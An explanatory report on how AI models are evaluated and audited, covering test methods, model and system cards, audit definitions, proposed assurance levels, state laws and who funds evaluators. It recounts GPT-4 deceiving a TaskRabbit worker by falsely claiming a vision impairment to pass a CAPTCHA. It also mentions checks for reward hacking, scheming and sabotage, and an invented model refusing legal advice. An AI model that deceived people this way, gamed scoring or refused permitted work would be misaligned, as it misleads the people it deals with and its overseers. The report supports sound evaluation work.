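# Model evaluations that are not audits: who tests machine learning models, what they test, and what the public learns

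## What is a model evaluation, and why are the results published?

A model evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a machine learning model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to the products built on a model and to the organisation that runs them. Developers evaluate their own models during training and before release, and government institutes, non-profits, companies and academics evaluate them from outside. An audit is more demanding. A qualified party examines a developer against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Most of what the public knows about AI models comes from tests that are not audits.

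The vocabulary is still unsettled. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked readers to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Some evaluators also use "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a single set of tasks that they give a model.

### Models, checkpoints and products

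A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure sets these numbers by repeatedly comparing the model's output with a target and adjusting the weights slightly. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described training its language models in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, and is then trained further to give answers that human raters prefer.

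A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave very differently. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had been trained to follow instructions, with the version it launched. When asked for step-by-step advice on laundering money, the early version helped and the launch version refused.

Most people use models only through products, in which a company has added instructions, filters, monitoring, usage rules and often tools such as web search. One model can also be part of many products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. A developer who receives a report of a fault needs to know which of these the reporter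 was using. Readers of a test result need the same information about what was tested, because the result describes one checkpoint in one setup.

### A small evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know how well a language model answers questions about short commercial contracts. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team writes 200 tasks, each with a contract, a question and a marking guide. It also writes a separate set of practice tasks, on which it tries different instructions and settings until the model performs as well as the team can make it. This work is called elicitation. The practice tasks have to be separate because adjusting the method on the scored tasks would inflate the score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists adjusting on the scored tasks among the most common and consequential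 mistakes in elicitation.

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the team runs all 200 tasks three times. A second language model, the grader, marks each answer right or wrong according to the guide. To check the grader, the team marks 60 of the answers by hand and agrees with it on 57.

The model gets 124 tasks right in the first run, 130 in the second and 127 in the third, for a total of 381 correct answers out of 600, or 63.5%. It solves 110 of the tasks in all three runs, 20 in two, 11 in one and 59 in none.

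How far the team can trust the 63.5% depends on what the number is supposed to describe. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the particular questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy on the 200 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs, which appears in only the 31 tasks with mixed results. The 95% error range is about 1.8 percentage points either way.

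To estimate the model's accuracy on contract questions in general, the team must also account for how the result might have differed with another 200 tasks. It gives each task a score between 0 and 1, takes the standard deviation of those scores (0.445), divides it by the square root of 200 and multiplies by 1.96. The error range is now 6.2 points either way, so the model's accuracy on such questions is plausibly anywhere from 57% to 70%.

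Three answers to the same question carry much of the same information, so a team that treated the 600 answers as independent might report a range of 3.9 points, which is too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, cites earlier work by Miller in which the correctly adjusted error is, in some cases, more than three times the error calculated as if answers were independent. Extra runs would not narrow the range much. A single run would have given a range of 6.7 points, and halving the present range would take roughly four times as many questions.

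If a rival model scores 67%, with similar error ranges, it has done better on these 200 tasks, but the evidence that it is better at contract questions in general is weak. NIST notes that two real models can differ significantly on the tasks in a test but not on the wider set of questions those tasks represent.

Finally, the team reads the transcripts. NAAIMES advises evaluators to look for models that misread the instructions, refuse to answer, or cheat, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. Suppose the model failed eight of the 59 unsolved tasks because it declined to give legal advice. The score of 63.5% then describes what the model did but understates what it can do, and a reader who sees only the score can't know this.

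### The main kinds of test

The contract test is a small benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that evaluators can apply to many models. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and make models easy to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once all the leading models score near the top, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and a model trained on the questions may score higher than its abilities justify.

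In red teaming, testers act as attackers and search for ways to make the model or product misbehave, changing their approach as they learn rather than following a fixed list of questions. In July 2025, for instance, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of security, since a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

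In expert probing, people who know a field well judge the model's answers to questions in it. OpenAI counted this as red teaming too, but its purpose is different, which is to find out how useful the model is to someone working in the field. Cybersecurity specialists whom OpenAI hired to examine GPT-4 found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks on them. Experts notice things that an automatic grader would miss, but the findings depend heavily on which experts the developer picks.

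A controlled study with human users, often called an uplift study, measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers typically assign participants at random to two groups, one that uses the model and one that has only what people would otherwise use, such as internet search. They then compare the results. OpenAI's testers made a rough comparison like this in 2023, when they put questions about weapons proliferation to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours. The exercise involved experts who already knew what to look for, so it could not show how much a novice would gain.

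In a review of test methods, an outside group examines someone else's evaluation and may never run the model itself. The group reads the test questions, prompts, marking guides and logs, and checks whether they support the conclusion. This takes far less work than repeating the evaluation, and it can expose a badly designed test. But the reviewers depend on the records the developer provides, unless they can also run some of the tests themselves.

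### Who runs the test, and what they can see

In an internal evaluation, also called first-party, the developer's own staff run the test. In an invited external evaluation, which writers on the subject call second-party or third-party testing, the developer gives an outside group access, often under a contract. In an uninvited external evaluation, the testers have no agreement with the developer and use only what is publicly available. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company knows its own model best but has an interest in the result, while outsiders may be free of that interest but lack the access needed to assess the risks properly.

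Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs to the model and see its outputs, much as a customer does. With gray-box access, they might also see the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can see everything, including the weights and the model's internal activity. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers currently have only black-box access.

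Developers sometimes give testers access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer every request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testers who use the public version have to work around its safeguards, and they cannot be sure whether a poor answer means the model is unable to do the task or is refusing without saying so.

### Evaluations as a transparency tool

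OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives three reasons for inviting outside assessments: to validate safety claims, to protect against blind spots and to increase transparency. The first two can be done in private, but transparency requires that people outside the developer learn something they could not otherwise check. For example, a published evaluation can show how often a chatbot's model is wrong across thousands of questions, or what the model would do before its safety training. Users can notice individual wrong answers, but they can't learn either of these things from using the chatbot.

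How much information publication provides depends on the report. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. They also accept that some details should stay confidential because publishing them would help an attacker. What publication can offer is therefore limited, and the limits differ between readers.

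Models affect many members of the public who never chose to use them, for example when an employer or the police use one. These people need a plain account of what a model can do, how it fails and whom the failures hurt. Few of them can check the technical work, so they also need to know who did the testing and who paid for it.

Customers want to know whether the version of the model they would buy will work for their purpose. A general ranking may not tell them. NAAIMES gives the example of two employers using hiring software. One mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates and the other wants to filter out unqualified ones, so they should judge the same software by different measures.

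Regulators need evidence that a developer has obeyed the law or kept its word. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observes in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) that testing a specific claim lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and that consumer protection law already provides remedies against false claims. Regulators can also see material that would be unsafe to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to a company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version.

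### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) did much to establish the practice of publishing test results alongside a model with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They observed that machine learning had no standard way of documenting how a model performs, and that serious faults had been found only after companies put their models into use. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

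Their remedy was a "model card", a record of one or two pages for each released model. It would state who made the model, what it was and was not meant for, how the developer had tested it and on what data, and any ethical concerns. Above all, the card would break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a model with a good average result can still do badly for some people. A face-analysis model might do well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall, but badly on darker-skinned women. But developers would fill in the cards themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues did not ask them to reveal proprietary training techniques. Many developers took up the idea, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) studied about 32,000 model cards.

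OpenAI drew on the proposal when it wrote the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. The card was much longer, dealt mostly with risks and safeguards, and covered usage rules and monitoring as well as the model. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and eventually recruited more than 50, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. It acknowledged that its selection favoured highly educated people and those with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

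One of the invited groups was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. By OpenAI's account, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In the best-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual labour, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

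ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective at the overall task, though this finding was preliminary. ARC could not train the model further for the task, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the launched model would require tests without those two restrictions.

Published cards and outside tests before release have since become common among leading developers. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it had worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had several months with snapshots from different stages of training. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists red teamers by name. Outside testers now also publish their own accounts. On September 22, 2026, for example, METR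 released a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

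## How does an evaluation differ from a formal audit?

An evaluation can end with a score, as the contract test did, whereas an audit has to end with a judgement that someone other than the developer vouches for. Hardly anyone disputes this general difference, but people disagree about how much more an examination needs to count as an audit. They use the word for anything from a researcher's experiment on a public website to a year-long inspection of a company's records.

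### Four meanings of "audit"

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Both are forms of assessment. An audit is a stricter form, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to provide assurance. For audits of frontier AI developers, meaning companies whose models are no more than about a year behind the best, Brundage and colleagues also require the auditor to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

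Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true or that someone has met a standard. The word also refers to the work that produces this confidence. Assurance comes in degrees, and auditors in other industries offer either "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance, neither of which is a guarantee.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) requires much less. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. NTIA accepts that companies can audit their own systems, but reserves the word for independent evaluations to distinguish them from other kinds. The auditor may check only the developer's claims, or may assess more broadly whether the system deserves trust. The definition does not require private records, a professional qualification or a formal opinion. If a university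 laboratory published a marking scheme and used it to score a public chatbot, the work would count as an audit under NTIA's definition, though Brundage and colleagues would call it an evaluation.

The narrowest definition comes from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. ForHumanity's *Taxonomy* contrasts an audit "with a small 'a'", a casual term for any deep look at an algorithm's fairness or transparency, with Audit with a capital "A", which follows principles that the financial sector developed over many years. In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's statements against accounting rules that neither of them wrote, then signs an opinion that lenders and investors rely on. Some writers on algorithms use the term "criterion audit" for a similar examination, in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation meets criteria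 fixed beforehand. ForHumanity complains that loose use of the word "audit" has confused the public and the owners of algorithms.

The fourth meaning comes from social science rather than accounting. Social scientists have long run "audit studies" to detect discrimination. Typically, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that are alike except for the applicant's apparent race or sex, and count how often each gets a reply. The researchers see only what any applicant would see, and the employers do not know about the study. Computer scientists adapted the method to software by giving an algorithm inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the outputs. This is why many uninvited tests, including outside tests of commercial face-analysis systems, are called "audits" although no auditor in ForHumanity's sense took part. A financial auditor can do little unless the company shares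 its books, whereas an audit study works best when its subjects have no chance to behave better than usual.

The meaning of "audit" matters when a company announces that outsiders have audited its product. A customer who thinks of accounting will assume that the auditors inspected private records and would have faced penalties for a careless opinion, but the company may mean only that some academics ran tests.

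### What an examination asks, and who controls it

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties non-profit, tried to avoid the argument over names. Her *Assessing AI* (2025) sorts examinations by scope and degree of independence, whatever their authors call them.

Tests have four levels of scope, from broad to narrow. In an exploratory test, testers look for any harm they can find. In a structured test, they go through a defined list of possible harms. In a focused test, they examine a single harm or check whether the developer meets a procedural requirement. In a specific test, they measure one harm using a set benchmark, metric or requirement. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, an exploratory test might let doctors and patients use it freely for a week and report whatever worries them. A specific test might check whether it recommends a dangerous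 dose in response to fewer than 1% of 5,000 prepared questions.

Independence depends on who decides which systems the testers may examine, what they may ask and what they may disclose. It is low when a company assesses itself, and medium when a credible outsider with little stake in the result verifies a system or a business practice. It is high only when nobody can limit the testers' questions or how they describe their findings.

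On this scale, a formal audit in which a developer hires a firm to check a list of requirements would normally have medium independence, because the contract defines what the firm looks at. An academic who tests the public product without permission has more freedom but sees far less of the system. Bogen also points out that scope and independence can vary separately, so a company can run a very specific test on itself and still learn something it can act on.

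### Six tests of an audit

Bogen's map shows where an examination stands but not the point where it becomes an audit. The definitions and financial auditing practice suggest six things to check.

The criteria should be set before the result is known. The contract test produced a score of 63.5% but didn't establish whether that was good enough. An auditor needs a criterion that somebody has already set, such as "at least 80% on this test" or "the head of safety approves every release in writing". Bogen recommends that evaluators also decide the acceptable range of results before they start. A developer that sees the score first can always decide that it is acceptable.

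Auditors should also be subject to rules on independence. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

Auditors have a right of access, while most invited evaluators see only what the developer chooses to show them. An auditor can ask for a record and treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. International and US financial auditing standards both provide for this, and Brundage and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

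An audit also has to end in a conclusion that other people may rely on. The auditor says whether the developer met the criteria, how certain that conclusion is, and what the audit did not examine. For AI, the conclusion needs an expiry condition, because a developer can change a system within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption behind it stops being true.

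An accountant who signs a careless audit opinion can lose the right to practise, while an evaluator who publishes a careless test mainly risks their reputation. To close this gap, Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Finally, a bad audit result should lead to a repair, a second check, a penalty or at least a report to someone with the power to act. An evaluation can have the same effects, but only if the developer or a regulator decides to respond.

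### Three invented cases

Suppose a university group asks a public chatbot 1,000 questions about income tax and finds that 12% of the answers would lead a taxpayer to file a wrong return. The group has no contact with the developer, and publishes its questions and marking guide. This is an evaluation because nobody set an acceptable error rate beforehand, the group cannot inspect the developer's records, and the developer has no duty to reply. It might still count as an audit under NTIA's definition, since the criteria are transparent and the testers are independent. Unlike many auditors, the group can publish whatever it finds and let anyone repeat the work.

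Suppose a developer's safety policy requires three steps before every release: a test for dangerous hacking abilities, written approval from the head of safety and a report to the board. A law obliges the developer to hire an outside firm each year to check that it follows the policy. The firm, which has no other business with the developer, examines the records of all 12 releases that year and interviews the staff involved. It finds that two releases went ahead before the written approval arrived. A named partner signs an opinion saying so, the developer must publish it, and the next year's auditors will check for the same fault. This is an audit, although nobody at the firm tested a model. The developer could follow its policy, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if the hacking test was poor.

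The third case is borderline. A developer writes a report arguing that its new model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and invites a non-profit to review the argument. For four weeks the reviewers read an unredacted version of the report, question staff and run their own tests on several checkpoints. They then publish a statement that they agree with the conclusion but find two of the supporting arguments weak. The reviewers check a definite claim using private information, and they reach a conclusion that outsiders can use. But the developer can refuse any of their requests, no outside body oversees their work, and nothing obliges the developer to repair the two weak arguments. Someone who cares mainly about the quality of the work could reasonably call this an audit, but someone who wants to know who will answer for a mistake should not.

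### The AI Assurance Levels

To handle such cases, Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead of setting a single threshold. The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and what kinds of error or deceit the auditor cannot rule out. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

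The cost estimates in the table are Brundage and colleagues' own, and they describe them as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
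| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
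| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they accept most of what the developer tells them, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat a sample of the developer's tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get.

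At AAL-3, auditors can look into any decision, and someone other than the developer pays them. They also track the developer's computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the figures. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

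Access to a model, however deep, is not enough to move up the levels, because the higher ones concern the whole company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a company by one of its parts, and describe four ways of making it:

- The auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model escapes their attention.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a new tool after the test, so the results no longer describe the product.
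- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination, for instance when software strings a model's answers together into a long series of actions.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights poorly guarded, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

A model evaluation can be accurate and still leave all four possibilities open.

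These gaps explain why Brundage and colleagues place the best practice they found, as of December 2025, at level 1 (AAL-1). Developers gave most outsiders only black-box access and usually allowed one-off tests under confidential contracts. Few of these tests examined how a company governs itself. Some engagements went deeper, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. But work at this level is short, covers mainly one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements, so its conclusions go out of date quickly and reveal little about the company as a whole.

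Even calling such work a level 1 audit may be generous. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields, and they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, whose review the paper treats as an early audit. Brundage and colleagues include level 1 because such work gives meaningful evidence beyond a developer's self-assessment. They recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible.

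### Laws that require disclosure

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish their own assessments but do not require anyone else to check them. California's SB 53 is the template for the American laws. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, it applies to developers with revenues above $500 million that train models with a specified amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report describing their risk assessments and disclosing whether they used third parties. A developer that used none can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

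Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, thinks this leaves the law hard to enforce. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, the state may act only in fairly egregious cases. The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. An audit alone would not answer this second objection.

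The group preferred New York's RAISE Act. The version it described required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, but New York has since amended the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act and California's law as following the same basic template. Neither state requires an independent audit.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code fully covers both deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the California and New York laws cover each only in part. Signatories also commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. This goes beyond disclosure, but evaluating a model is different from auditing each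 year whether the company keeps its promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois broke with this pattern in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires audits. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

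The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has one short line on evaluators and more than two pages of rules for auditors. The line requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The act does not specify who may be an evaluator, what they should see or whether they may publish.

From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and belongs to a group that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither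 side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. It must also disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

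Of the six tests, the act does well on independence, access and publication but is weaker on criteria. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer set those thresholds. An auditor could therefore give a clean opinion to a company that had faithfully followed an undemanding framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation found the same weakness in SB 53, and an annual audit does not remove it. The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe standards for examining frontier AI as nascent.

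The act only partly provides for accountability and follow-up. It does not license auditors or set its own penalty for negligent ones. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million if it does so again. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the act entitles the attorney general only to a redacted version of the audit report.

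A developer can comply with the Illinois act by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved, but the state may approve only a standard that requires third-party audits at least roughly equivalent to those the act requires.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls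 are working. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The third layer treats two roles as interchangeable that Illinois's law separates. A company could satisfy it with a team that spends months on the company's records, or with one that runs a few benchmarks on a model. Press coverage blurred the difference further. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions only "independent auditors", so its readers could easily have concluded that the companies had all agreed to audits.

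The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Pilot schemes have since placed outside evaluators inside the companies.

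### Should evaluations become more like audits?

Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, has argued for stricter terms. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favour accredited assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and customers could not easily tell the difference.

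Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and later reports favourably on them. In another example, the evaluator agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out major risks, and customers take the good result as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' own work. Illinois had already shown that legislators could write basic rules on competence, money and access. Some reformers would go further and have governments license the bodies that do the checking. Schellman's commercial interest does not make Desai's examples less plausible, but it is a reason for caution about accreditation, which certifies that an assessor follows proper procedures and may be weak evidence that they can find a fault in a language model.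 Desai accepts part of this point, writing that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

One argument for keeping evaluation informal is that the methods are immature. A criterion audit is only as good as its criteria, and Brundage and colleagues report that existing benchmarks have problems with quality, with test questions leaking into training data, and with whether they measure what they claim to. An audit rule that named one of these benchmarks would make developers keep using it after researchers had found a better one, and would give a weak test more authority than it deserves.

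Fixed criteria can also stop testers from finding problems that nobody expected. Bogen therefore warns policymakers not to pursue specificity at the expense of broader, open-ended inquiry. Few people writing a checklist in 2022 would have thought to test for anything like GPT-4's false reply to the TaskRabbit worker, which the evaluators found because they had given the model a broad goal.

Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when financial auditors depend on a few large clients. They add that auditors who concentrate on procedure can miss systemic problems, and that the public tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Giving an immature test formal status could create the same misplaced confidence in AI. Even a level 1 engagement costs $300,000 or more, so a strict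 regime could leave auditing to a few large firms and push out the academics and small non-profits who now do much of the exploratory work.

But informality also suits developers. Under the present private arrangements, Brundage and colleagues observe, a developer can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. This influence does not help testers explore. The arguments for informality are strong for the choice of test but much weaker for the terms on which testers work. Rules requiring evaluators to disclose who paid them, or forbidding developers to suppress bad results, would not force anyone to keep using a poor benchmark.

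Penetration testing, in which companies hire specialists to break into their computer systems, already works this way. The testers improvise, look for weaknesses that aren't on any checklist, and combine small flaws into serious ones. They work under a contract and then help the company fix what they find.

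## Who evaluates models, and who pays them?

Developers run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it and looked up who funds that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or about two per card.

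There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones appear in different developers' model cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the visible funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and researchers found it significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

This method covers only what organisations disclose. The 519 tests exclude any that a developer commissioned but left out of the card, and the map omits any donor that an evaluator didn't name. Developers run many tests during training that they never publish, so the true internal share is probably higher than 68%. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a two-month investigation.

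The table shows the usual position of each kind of evaluator, though individual agreements vary.

| Evaluator | Usual access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety team | Weights, internal records and every checkpoint | The developer | The developer |
| Specialist non-profit or firm | Pre-release versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Donors, governments or the developer | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
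| Government institute | Pre-release versions that developers volunteer | Taxpayers | The institute, within terms it agrees with the developer |
| University group | Public products and downloadable models | Research grants, often with free credits from model providers | The researchers |
| Benchmark group | Mostly public models | Mainly donors | The group |
| Rival developer | Special access with fewer safeguards | The rival | Both companies |

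### In-house teams and outside specialists

A developer's own safety staff can test any checkpoint, inspect the weights and repeat an experiment the same afternoon. But their employer sets the release date and decides which results to publish, and a bad result may delay a product their colleagues have worked on for months.

Outside testing of frontier models depends on a small group of specialists, most of whom concentrate on one kind of risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI described how they divided the work on o3, a model it released that year. METR measured how well the model could work on its own and looked for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Pattern Labs, since renamed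 Irregular, tested hacking skills such as evading detection and exploiting vulnerabilities. The British and American government institutes also tested the model.

SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Its Virology Capabilities Test is among the independent evaluations that OpenAI lists for its models. Transluce makes software for analysing how AI agents behave. It agreed in November 2026 to review OpenAI's own tests for model faults such as deception and manipulation, according to its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

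Large consultancies have also entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers change with the wording of a prompt.

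### Universities and benchmark groups

University researchers mostly test models after release, either through the interfaces customers use or by downloading models whose weights are public. They do much of the work on bias and harmful content, topics that developers' own reports often cover in little detail. They can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but their results usually come too late to inform the developer's decision to release the model.

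Benchmark groups write tests, run them on many models and publish comparisons. They often depend on philanthropy. Epoch AI, which produces the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, lists the donations of $70,000 or more it has received in *Support us*. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, heads the list, having given at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This money frees Epoch AI from relying on developers, but a group with one very large donor has to care what that donor thinks is worth measuring.

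### Rival developers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. A rival has the staff, computing power and test suites to do this well, doesn't need a fee, and has no reason to be lenient. According to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, each company gave the other special access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI noted that GPT-5 was not included because it had not yet been released.

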